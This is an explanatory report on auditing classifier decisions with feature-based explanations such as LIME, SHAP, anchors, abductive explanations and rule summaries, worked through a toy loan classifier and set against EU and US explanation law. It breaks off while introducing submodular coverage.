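# Feature-Based Explanations for Auditing Classifier Decisions: Coverage and Robustness

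## What an auditor receives and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", and a bank's credit model sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The class assigned to an input is the classifier's decision, and the properties of the input that it uses, such as an applicant's income or a word in an email, are its features. Many classifiers learn from past examples and can be so intricate that even their developers cannot briefly state why a particular application was refused. A feature-based explanation is an attempt to do this by naming the few features that led to the decision.

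An auditor is a party, such as a regulator or consumer group, that checks a classifier or the explanations that come with it, usually from outside. The provider runs the classifier and supplies the explanations. A test score, the obvious thing to request from the provider, can mislead an auditor. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. An explanation of one decision showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so relying on these words raised the test score.

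The figures from here on come from a much smaller classifier, which takes four yes/no features of a loan applicant: missed payment, low income, high debt, and under 25. It refuses the loan if there is a missed payment, or if income is low and debt is high. Being under 25 has no effect. All 16 combinations of answers are equally likely. Eight include a missed payment. Four include both low income and high debt, but two of those also include a missed payment, so they add only two refusals. The classifier therefore refuses 10 combinations and approves 6.

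### What the auditor can see

Anyone with this classifier's code can read off the two conditions, but auditors often have much less. An auditor with the least access has only a file of past inputs, each with its decision and the provider's explanation. This is enough to catch contradictions, such as an explanation that attributes a rejection to a missed payment when the file contains an approved applicant who also missed one. But the auditor cannot test cases that are not in the file, and has to trust the provider that the explanations came from the classifier in use.

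With query access, the auditor can also choose the inputs. The auditor invents an applicant, notes the decision, changes one answer and submits the application again. Sixteen queries are enough to learn the loan classifier's decision on every possible input. A classifier with thirty yes/no features has over a billion possible inputs, so the auditor has to test a sample and accept some uncertainty.

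An auditor with access to the model itself gets the code and the learned parameters, and perhaps the training data. If the model is a short list of conditions, these fully explain its decisions. They explain less about a large neural network, because its decisions result from many layers of arithmetic and may not hinge on any single step. The auditor can still run any test on the actual system without going through the provider, which neither of the weaker forms of access allows.

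### Why providers have to explain

Auditors receive explanations largely because the law entitles the people affected to them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects an applicant to state the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally comply by listing at most four coded reasons, such as card balances that are too high for the credit limits, which is in effect a feature-based explanation.

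In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers disputed for years whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own decision. The Court of Justice has since held that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), describes the case. An algorithm had rated a woman as too unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to give her the reasons, partly on the grounds that they were trade secrets. The Court required it to explain the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. BEUC also argues that the Court's standard applies to the EU's AI Act. This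 is plausible because the wording is similar, but the ruling concerned only the GDPR, and BEUC campaigned for the right in question.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The decision must be based on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a real version of the loan classifier would qualify. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer", must provide the explanation. (The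 Act uses "provider" for the developer, but here it means whoever runs the classifier and explains it.) Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant such an explanation.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it will have no practical effect for the following sixteen months. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave consumers the August date before this year's amendments, which did not change it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It postpones three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that make a system "high-risk", and for the listed uses those rules now start on 2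 December 2027. When the Omnibus was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained that Article 86 may formally apply but has no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. The adopted text keeps the feature on which that reasoning depends.

Some borrowers may wait longer for Article 86 to apply. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep an old, unaltered credit model outside Article 86 altogether.

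These rights belong to the applicant, not to an auditor, and a consumer group that collects explanations from many applicants obtains only records. Public authorities can obtain more. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, may order operators to provide access to their systems and explain them, may inspect their premises, and may appoint independent auditors to help. Its remit is mainly limited to systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group and to systems inside very large online platforms. A credit model that a bank built itself would normally fall to a national authority instead.

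### Three forms of explanation

If the loan classifier refuses an applicant under 25 with low income, high debt and no missed payments, a provider could explain the decision in three ways.

- An **attribution** gives each feature a number for its contribution to the decision. Here: low income +0.29, high debt +0.29, no missed payment −0.21, under 25 zero. A positive number pushes towards refusal.
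- A **rule** lists a few feature values and claims that inputs with those values get the same decision. Here: low income and high debt, therefore refusal.
- A **counterfactual** describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Here: with low debt, she would have got the loan.

All three are correct. Another correct counterfactual is that she would have got the loan with a higher income, and the provider can choose which counterfactual to give. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) points out that rules and counterfactuals often leave such a choice open, whereas SHAP, a widely used attribution method, always gives a single answer once its settings are fixed.

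Most classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a decision, for instance by refusing whenever the score is positive. Attribution methods usually explain the score or a probability rather than the decision, and the two most familiar methods do this differently.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, experiments on altered copies of the input. To explain a decision about an email, it makes thousands of copies with randomly chosen words left out, runs every copy through the classifier and records the outputs. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, so that close copies count for more; σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Then it looks for a simple weighted sum g, using at most K words, that best imitates the classifier f on these copies. In symbols, it tries to make

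Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. It does so approximately, first picking K words with a standard selection technique (Lasso) and then fitting their weights by least squares. Those weights are the explanation. In the authors' example of a flu diagnosis, "sneeze" and "headache" come out with positive weights and "no fatigue" with a negative one.

LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals, but it must run the classifier on thousands of altered copies of the input. An auditor who has only records therefore cannot run LIME and has to accept the provider's run. With 5,000 copies, a laptop in 2016 took under three seconds to explain one decision of a model made up of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for one decision of a large image network. LIME is also limited because it explains each decision as a weighted sum. In the loan classifier, low income counts against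 an applicant only when debt is also high, and no sum of separate contributions can reproduce that condition exactly. LIME can report how poorly the weighted sum fits the classifier, which is a useful figure for an auditor to request.

SHAP borrows from game theory the idea of sharing out a joint result among the players. It fixes some of the applicant's features, averages the classifier's output over the remaining ones, and watches how the average moves as it fixes one feature more. Write refusal as 1 and approval as 0. With nothing fixed, the loan classifier's average is 10/16. For the refused applicant above, SHAP arrives at the number for low income like this (age never changes an average, so it can stay out of the sum):

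- Fixing low income first moves the average from 5/8 to 3/4, a gain of 1/8.
- Fixing it after high debt moves the average from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4.
- Fixing it after the clean payment record moves the average from 1/4 to 1/2, again 1/4.
- Fixing it after both moves the average from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2.

Three features can come in six orders. Low income is first in two of them, last in two, and second once after each of the other features. Its gain therefore has a weight of 1/3 when it comes first, 1/6 when it comes second after debt, 1/6 when it comes second after payment record, and 1/3 when it comes last. The weighted gains add up to 7/24, or about 0.29. The total for high debt is the same by symmetry, and the total for the clean payment record is −5/24. The three totals sum to 9/24, which is the difference between this applicant's value of 1 and the average of 10/16.

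If she also has a missed payment, the attribution for low income falls from 7/24 to 2/24, although her income has not changed. An attribution describes one applicant's decision, so reading it as a general weight that the classifier puts on income is risky. The exception is a classifier whose score is a weighted sum. Günther and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that LIME and SHAP both recover the true coefficients of such a classifier.

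SHAP also has two common versions, which can disagree on real data. One averages the classifier's output over the remaining features' values in the whole population, while the other uses only people who share the features already fixed. The two agree on the loan classifier because all feature combinations are equally likely. If younger applicants missed payments more often, the second version could give "under 25" a number above zero even though the classifier ignores age, while the first would still give zero. An auditor looking for age discrimination therefore needs to know which version produced the number.

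### Precision and coverage

A rule makes a claim about other inputs too, and that makes it possible to measure. Write A for the rule's conditions, c for the decision it claims, and f(x) for the classifier's decision on an input x. Then

precision = Pr[ f(x) = c, given that x satisfies A ]

coverage = Pr[ x satisfies A ].

Precision is the share of matching inputs that really get the claimed decision. Coverage is the share of inputs that match at all. For four rules that all claim refusal, the loan classifier gives these figures:

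| Conditions of the rule | Inputs that match | Of these, refused | Precision | Coverage of all inputs | Coverage of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8/16 | 8/10 |
| Low income and high debt | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4/16 | 4/10 |
| Low income | 8 | 6 | 3/4 | 8/16 | 6/10 |
| Under 25 | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 8/16 | 5/10 |

Dropping "high debt" from the second rule doubles its coverage and reduces its precision by a quarter. Shorter rules usually apply to more people and are wrong about more of them. Precision means little unless it is compared with the overall rate of the decision. The age rule in the last row has a precision of 5/8, but the classifier refuses 10/16 of everybody, which is the same fraction, so this precision is no evidence that age is related to refusals.

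The last two columns differ only in what they are shares of, and providers can quote either. Counting in a dataset gives another figure. Suppose a provider's file holds 1,000 real applications, and 100 of the applicants had missed a payment. In that file, "missed payment" has a coverage of 10%, compared with 50% in the equal-odds calculation. Its precision is still 1, because the rule holds for every possible applicant. The precision of an imperfect rule, however, depends on the population in which it is measured. Suppose 400 applicants had low incomes, of whom 40 had missed a payment and another 20 had high debt. The classifier refused only those 60, so the precision of "low income" falls from 75% to 15%, even though the classifier has not changed.

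Attributions have no precision or coverage in this sense. An attribution such as "+0.29 for low income" includes no conditions that another applicant could match, so an auditor can't calculate either measure until the provider also states which other applicants the numbers apply to. A counterfactual is easier to check because the auditor needs only one query, on the altered application. An auditor who has only records can check it only if they include an applicant who matches the altered application.

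For a set of rules, coverage is the share of inputs that match at least one of them. "Missed payment" and "low income and high debt" together match 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 inputs, which is 62.5% of all 16 inputs and 100% of the 10 refusals. One provider might therefore report 62.5% coverage and another 100% for the same two rules on the same classifier. Refusal rules with perfect precision can't cover more than 62.5% of all inputs, because the other six inputs are approvals. Anyone can find these two rules by eye when there are only four features, but finding even one short rule of high precision among thousands of features takes a search.

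## How one decision is reduced to a few features

An input with thirty yes/no features satisfies more than a billion possible rules, one for every selection of its features. That is too many to test, so a method needs a way to search and a test for when a selection is good enough. The four methods below look for features that are "sufficient" for a decision, meaning roughly that the decision stays the same whatever the other features are. The methods differ in which values of the other features they consider.

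The test cases are two applicants from the loan example, Ana and Ben. Ana, the refused applicant from before, is under 25 and has low income, high debt and no missed payments. Ben has the same profile plus a missed payment, so there are two separate reasons for his refusal.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that is almost always right. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a rule that the input satisfies and whose precision is at least τ, a threshold they set to 0.95. Many rules may pass, so the method looks for the one with the highest coverage:

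maximise coverage(A), subject to Pr[ precision(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is there because the method estimates precision from samples and can be wrong. The accepted risk of error, δ, is 0.05.

Precision and coverage here are measured as proportions of altered copies of the input, and the user has to choose how to make the copies. For a row in a table, the method takes a random row from a validation set and overwrites the features named in the rule with the input's values. For a sentence, it keeps the words in the rule and swaps the others for words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. For a photo, it keeps the patches in the rule and lays another picture over the rest. The paper calls the resulting images bizarre.

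The simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Ana's first round has four candidates. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, "low income" and "high debt" each have a precision of 3/4, "under 25" has 5/8, and "no missed payment" has 1/4. None reaches 0.95, so the search continues. If the method keeps "low income", adding "no missed payment" gives a precision of 1/2, "under 25" gives 3/4, and "high debt" gives 1. "Low income and high debt" is therefore the anchor, with a coverage of 4/16.

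These precisions are exact only because the example is tiny. Normally each one is an estimate that takes queries to make, and it would be wasteful to use as many on a hopeless candidate as on a close contender. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat choosing a rule as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is a machine, and the method pulls its arm by generating a copy that satisfies the rule and running the classifier on it. The payout is 1 if the decision matches the original one and 0 otherwise.

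An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, chooses which candidates to sample. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step, it takes one sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound is no more than ε above the first candidate's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selected candidate's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. The method sets ε to 0.1, which is quite loose, but the selected candidate must also pass a separate test, in which sampling continues until its whole confidence interval lies above or below 0.95.

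Adding one condition at a time makes a poor first choice permanent. It also favours short rules, which usually have high coverage but not always the highest. The full method therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round and returns the anchor with the highest coverage of all those it finds. It can drop any unfinished rule whose coverage is already lower than the best anchor's so far, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage.

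For Ben, the search finds "missed payment" in the first round, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 8/16. "Low income and high debt" covers only 4/16, so the search discards it. Ben's anchor is correct, but it leaves out the other reason for the decision about him.

Every decision has an anchor, since a rule that lists all the input's features always predicts the classifier's output correctly. Near the classifier's decision boundary, however, an anchor can be too long to help much. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom an income classifier puts above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his country and occupation. They concede that LIME may be the better choice in such cases, although its users may still wrongly apply the explanation to other inputs.

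### What the anchor experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets (incomes, re-arrests of released prisoners, and loans from the Lending Club website), with three classifiers for each. They generated explanations from one part of the data and simulated users applying them to another. One simulated user applied each LIME explanation to every new case. Another applied it only when it gave a probability above a cut-off, which the researchers had tuned so that the precision matched that of anchors. All figures are percentages, averaged over individual explanations.

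| Data and classifier | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME applied everywhere | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
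| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors reach their target precision, give or take a point or two, but LIME with a cut-off has higher coverage in five of the table's nine rows. No real user could match that LIME coverage, because the cut-off was tuned on the test data. For the neural network that predicts re-arrests, an average anchor applies to about one case in ninety.

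A study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course compared two kinds of explanation, anchors and LIME. Each student worked with anchors on one dataset and with LIME on the other. The students first saw ten decisions without explanations, then one explanation, then a second. After each stage they predicted the classifier's decisions on ten new cases, and they could answer "I don't know". On the income data, 54.8% of the predictions they made were right without explanations, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. With the anchor they made predictions for only 43% of the cases, against 89% with LIME, and took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. In another task, students predicted a system's answers to questions about two photos. Their predictions were right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time with anchors, against 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME.

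Much of this gain comes from students knowing when to abstain, which an anchor makes easy because its conditions either hold or don't. But LIME was slightly ahead after two explanations on the income data, at 89.9% against 87.4%, and level with anchors after one explanation on the re-arrest data. Individual figures like these are rough because the study split 26 people between two kinds of explanation. The study is also eight years old and used the classifiers of its time.

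### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, work backwards from the complete input. Their method needs the classifier's score, and the decision counts as reached when the score is at least τ. To take a feature away, the method masks it, which means replacing its value with the average value in the data. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat with the remaining features until all are masked, and record the order.
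2. Put features back, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ again. The restored features form one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and start again with the remaining features. Stop when these can no longer reach τ by themselves.

The first step keeps removing features even after the score falls below τ, because the score can recover as more features are removed, and stopping at the first dip could miss a smaller subset.

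The loan classifier outputs no score, so let the score be the share of refusals when the masked features take random values. (Carter and colleagues found that masking with random draws had roughly the same effect as masking with averages.) In Ben's case, masking his age, then his debt, then his income leaves the score at 1, because the missed payment still forces a refusal. The missed payment is masked last, so it is restored first. It alone brings the score to 1, above the threshold τ of 0.95, so it forms the first subset. With the missed payment permanently masked, his other features still score 1, and a second round finds the subset "low income and high debt". Only his age is left, and it scores 5/8, which is below τ, so the search ends. It has found both reasons for Ben's refusal, whereas the anchor search found one. For Ana, it finds only the subset "low income and high debt".

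To find k subsets among p features, the method runs the classifier roughly p²k times, which is practical for a few hundred features. Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature in a subset can be masked without losing the decision. They also prove that masking all the subsets together changes the decision, unless the subsets already include every feature. They don't prove that a subset is the smallest possible, because the search tries only one order of removal. In their example of a beer review that a neural network rated highly for aroma, the method found three separate groups of words, each enough for the high rating.

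If τ is one half, the method returns no features for either applicant. With every feature masked, the loan classifier's score is 10/16, which exceeds one half. No feature has to be present for a refusal, so the smallest sufficient subset is empty. Carter and colleagues call this a default decision, one that the classifier reaches even for the average input. They argue that it is hard even to say what aspect of such an input is responsible for the decision. For a bank that approves most people, the method could explain refusals but would explain little about approvals.

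Anchors have a similar but less obvious weakness. If a classifier approves 96% of all altered copies, even an irrelevant condition such as "over 25" passes the test. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their classifiers for tabular data on balanced datasets, so this problem is largely absent from their results.

The guarantee for a sufficient input subset also covers only one artificial input, in which every feature outside the subset is average. Real applicants are rarely average in everything else. Suppose the score is a weighted sum and Ana's high debt is enough for a refusal when her other features are masked. The classifier may still approve another applicant with the same debt if her income is high enough. The subset therefore isn't a rule in the sense used so far, and it comes with no precision or coverage figures.

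### Abductive explanations

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of feature values such that every possible input with those values gets the same decision, and no smaller selection from the set guarantees that decision. Without the second condition, the complete input would qualify as an explanation of its own decision.

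The standard way to find such an explanation, described in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), is to free the features one at a time, letting each take any value. Each time, a logic solver looks for values of the free features that would change the decision. If there are none, the feature stays free; otherwise it goes back into the explanation. Freeing Ana's age and then her payment record cannot change the decision, so both stay free. Freeing either her income or her debt as well would allow an approval, so both stay in the explanation. The result is again "low income and high debt", this time with a proof that no exception exists.

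Ben's explanation depends on the order in which the procedure frees his features. If it frees his missed payment first, the refusal still stands, and the procedure ends with "low income and high debt". If it frees his income first, it ends with "missed payment". Both explanations are minimal because neither contains a superfluous feature, although the first has two features and the second has one. Whoever runs the procedure chooses the order and so has some choice of explanation.

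*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves that the shortest explanation is easy to find for classifiers that compute a weighted sum and may give no decision when the sum is in a middle range. To explain a positive decision, the procedure sets every free feature to its worst possible value. It then fixes the feature whose actual value most improves this worst-case sum, and repeats until the sum clears the threshold.

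Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, cite the result that, for classifiers in general, testing whether a set of feature values forces the decision is co-NP-complete. Confirming that it does means ruling out every exception, and no known method avoids a search that grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. With thirty yes/no features and a three-condition rule, the other features can take 2²⁷ combinations, about 134 million. A solver can often skip most of them if it has the classifier's formula to reason about. For a black box, or a network too large to write down as a formula, Cooper and Amgoud see no alternative to trying all the combinations.

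The proof also covers only the decision, not the classifier's confidence in it. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* points out that two inputs can satisfy the same abductive explanation even when the classifier is highly confident about one and the other is near the decision boundary.

### When features depend on each other

Abductive explanations also multiply when features depend on each other. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier gives a positive decision to anyone who is a woman or pregnant. The decision for a pregnant woman has two minimal explanations, "woman" and "pregnant". The second is redundant because every pregnant person in the example is a woman.

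Dependence between features can also lead an explanation to include features the classifier never uses. Suppose everyone under 25 has a low income. That rules out 4 of the 16 combinations in the loan example. Among the remaining 12, "under 25 and high debt" always leads to refusal, so if only possible applicants count, it qualifies as an explanation for Ana. An auditor might well take it as proof of age discrimination, although the classifier ignores age.

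The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Cooper and Amgoud construct a classifier that uses only one feature, in a setting where that feature is present exactly when at least half of the others are. If there are twenty others, any ten that are present guarantee the decision. When all twenty are present, there are 184,756 such explanations, plus the one that names the feature the classifier actually uses.

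Cooper and Amgoud use coverage to remove these. They compare explanations by the set of possible inputs each one matches, and discard any whose set lies strictly inside another's. "Pregnant" matches only some of the people whom "woman" matches, so they discard it. They also discard "under 25 and high debt", because it matches 2 of the 12 possible applicants, both of whom are among the 4 matched by "low income and high debt". In the twenty-feature example, only the feature that the classifier uses remains. If several explanations match exactly the same inputs, the strictest version of the method keeps just one of them.

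This last step has a limit that matters for audits, because coverage cannot always show which feature the classifier uses. If everyone under 25 had a low income and everyone older had a higher one, "under 25 and high debt" and "low income and high debt" would match the same people, and the method could keep either.

Comparing coverage makes the computation harder still, because keeping an explanation requires ruling out every exception-free rival with wider coverage. Cooper and Amgoud place this test in the class Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than co-NP. They therefore also define versions that use only a dataset and work on black-box classifiers. With m records and n features, finding an ordinary explanation takes about mn² steps, and finding one that also passes the coverage comparison takes about m²n².

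Explanations that are only required to hold within a dataset can contradict each other. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a mouse a mammal because it gives its young milk, and labels an eagle not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations hold in a dataset without a platypus, which does both. Explanations that hold over the whole input space can't contradict each other, because the classifier would have to make both decisions about any animal that satisfied both explanations.

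### Summary-explanations

In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) chose a method that needs only a dataset of past cases with the classifier's decisions, plus the case to explain. It looks for a rule that the case satisfies and that has no exceptions in the dataset. In a lending example from *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the applicant would learn that all 594 other past applicants with an average of less than 48 months on file were also predicted to default. A lender that gives such a reason can't be contradicted by a past applicant in the dataset who met the same condition and got the loan.

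Rudin and Shaposhnik prefer the word "summary" because a rule like this can be true even if the classifier never uses the features in it. They judge a rule by its number of conditions and its support, which is coverage measured as the number of records that match the rule.

Finding the rule with the fewest conditions is a set cover problem. Each condition excludes some of the records with the opposite decision, and the rule must exclude all of them with as few conditions as possible. Suppose the file holds each of the 16 combinations once, so that Ana's rule has to exclude six approvals. "Low income" and "high debt" each exclude four of them, "under 25" excludes three, and "no missed payment" excludes none. Together, "low income" and "high debt" exclude all six. Set cover is NP-hard, but commercial solvers handle it well at moderate sizes. A second stage of the method looks for a rule with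 larger support, for example by relaxing a numerical threshold as far as possible without matching a record with the opposite decision.

The 2019 preprint reports tests on a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO published, which contains 9,871 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features. The tests produced 394,940 rules for several types of classifier. When numerical features were kept as numbers, rules had an average of 2.14 conditions and took less than 30 seconds to find on average. Their average support was 1,020, though a tenth of the rules had a support of 29 or less.

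Exact consistency is hard to achieve in large files, because a single contrary record breaks a rule and each added record could be contrary. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, measured this on samples from the same FICO data, allowing four conditions per rule. They also tried a relaxed, "q-consistent" rule, which requires only a share q of the matching records to have the claimed decision. They set q to 0.85, which in this report's terms is a minimum precision in the file. The figures are averages over 40 runs.

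| Records in the sample | Support, no exceptions | Support, q = 0.85 | Solving time, no exceptions | Solving time, q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 35 | 2 s | 6 s |
| 1,000 | 30 | 156 | 101 s | 2,375 s |
| 10,000 | 22 | not solved | 1,852 s | over 2 hours |

When no exceptions are allowed, support hardly grows as the file gets a hundred times larger, so coverage falls from 18% of the records to about 0.2%. (Peng and colleagues use a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large values and probably explains part of the gap between their figures and Rudin and Shaposhnik's average of 1,020.) With 1,000 records, tolerating 15% exceptions makes support five times as large, but solving takes more than twenty times as long because the solver has to select which contrary records to let in instead of keeping them all out.

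Peng and colleagues avoid this by solving forty small problems instead of one large one. Each uses 100 records and a quarter of the available conditions, with a preference for conditions that are common among records with the same decision and rare among the others. This takes about four seconds at any file size. At 10,000 records, the rules have an average support of 962, but their average consistency is 0.77, well below the intended 0.85. Part of the added support therefore comes from accepting less consistent rules.

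One can also limit the number of features in the rule and see how many errors remain. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) does this with a constraint solver, which looks for the features that determine a black box's output with the fewest errors on a set of samples. This problem is also intractable in general, even with two classes.

### Sufficient against what

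All four methods select the same two features for Ana's decision because her case is simple and the example has no gaps. On real data, the same wording can mean quite different things.

| Method | What the other features may be | Exceptions allowed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Whatever occurs in the altered copies | Up to 5% of copies at τ = 0.95, with high probability | Queries |
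| Sufficient input subsets | Average values only | Does not arise, as there is one masked input | Queries that return a score |
| Abductive explanations | Anything possible | None | The model itself |
| Summary-explanations | Whatever occurs in the file | None, or a share of 1 − q | Records with decisions |

The rule "low income, therefore refusal" has exceptions somewhere in the input space, so it can't be an abductive explanation. It could still be an anchor if nearly all the rows in the validation set had high debt, since the altered copies would then have high debt too and the classifier would refuse them. It could also be a summary-explanation if the file contained no approved applicant with a low income. An auditor who reads "low income is sufficient" in a provider's report needs to know which of these claims the provider is making.

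The difference matters most for protected features. One anchor from the re-arrest data includes the condition that the person is black, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the classifier would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. Rudin and Shaposhnik warn against this kind of inference because race correlates with age and criminal record in such data, so a rule that includes race can describe a classifier that doesn't use it. Both can be right because their methods test rules differently. The anchor method overwrites race in rows taken at random, which breaks its link with age and criminal record. If the classifier didn't use race, adding the condition would not raise the true precision, and only sampling error could make it look useful. A summary-explanation is tested on the unaltered records, where the correlations remain, so race in such a rule is much weaker evidence that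 the classifier uses it.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how much coverage to give up for precision. At 0.7 instead of 0.95, Ana's anchor would be "low income" alone, with twice the coverage. An auditor looking for exceptions is better off with the exact rule, because a single contrary case refutes it. At a precision of 0.95, a few contrary cases are expected, so the auditor needs a larger sample to show that the provider's figure is wrong.

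### Wider rules without exceptions

Several papers from 2026 try to widen abductive explanations without giving up their proof. This is most needed for numerical features, where an explanation such as "Income of 18,400 and debt of 9,700, therefore refusal" may have no exceptions but applies to practically nobody else. Earlier work replaced each value with a range around it and called the result an inflated abductive explanation. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) addresses the problem that widening one range can leave less room to widen another. For example, if the explanation allows incomes up to 25,000, it may be able to allow only slightly lower debts before the ranges include someone the classifier would approve.

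The paper introduces two methods, Onestep and Twostep. Onestep can widen some ranges so much that others become very narrow, which Twostep is meant to prevent. In tests on twelve datasets, explanations from Twostep covered 72.60% more cases in the best result, for 55.65% more computing time. The tests measured coverage on synthetic cases as well as on the original data, because a real dataset may contain too few matching cases to show how widely a rule applies. This kind of widening takes more computing time but, unlike q-consistency, does not reduce precision. It still requires access to the model, so an auditor with only queries or records would have to rely on the provider to run it.

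A set of pixels is a poor explanation of an image classifier's decision, even when it is provably sufficient for that decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds abductive explanations from concepts instead. Since each image can have several explanations, the method picks a limited number that together cover as many images as possible.

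## How a small set is chosen to account for many decisions

Methods that explain one decision at a time produce more rules than anyone can read. Rudin and Shaposhnik's tests produced almost 400,000. An auditor with time to read only ten would want the ten that together account for the most decisions.

### The maximum coverage problem

Suppose the auditor has a list of decisions and a list of candidate rules. Say that a rule explains a decision if the input meets the rule's conditions and the classifier made the decision that the rule claims. For any set S of rules, let

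f(S) = the number of listed decisions that at least one rule in S explains.

The maximum coverage problem is to find the set of at most k rules with the largest f(S). Dividing f(S) by the number of listed decisions gives the share of them that the set covers.

A decision that two rules explain counts only once, so the value of a rule depends on which other rules are in the set. The k rules that explain the most decisions individually may therefore not explain the most together if they overlap. Trying every combination is practical only when k is small. With 1,000 candidates and k = 2, there are 499,500 pairs, which a laptop can check. With k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, far too many for any computer to check.

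Finding the best k rules is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An efficient method would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof follows easily from set cover, the NP-hard problem behind summary-explanations. One version of set cover is to decide whether some k sets can cover a whole list. An efficient method for finding the best k rules would solve this version too, because we could check whether those rules explain every decision.

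### Greedy selection

The usual workaround is a greedy algorithm. It starts with no rules and repeatedly adds the one that explains the most decisions not yet explained, until it has k rules. To pick ten rules from 1,000, it does about 10,000 calculations of how many more decisions a rule would explain.

This can miss the best set. Suppose there are 12 decisions, three candidate rules and room for two:

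| Rule | Decisions it explains | Gain as first pick | Gain after C | Gain after C and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7–12 | 6 | 3 | – |
| C | 1–4 and 7–9 | 7 | – | – |

The greedy method picks C first because C explains seven decisions, while A and B explain six each. It then picks B, which adds decisions 10, 11 and 12 and brings the total explained to 10. Picking A and B would have explained all 12.

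The gains in the table shrink from left to right. B would add six decisions at the start but only three after C. A measure on sets is "submodular" if this holds in general, so that an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

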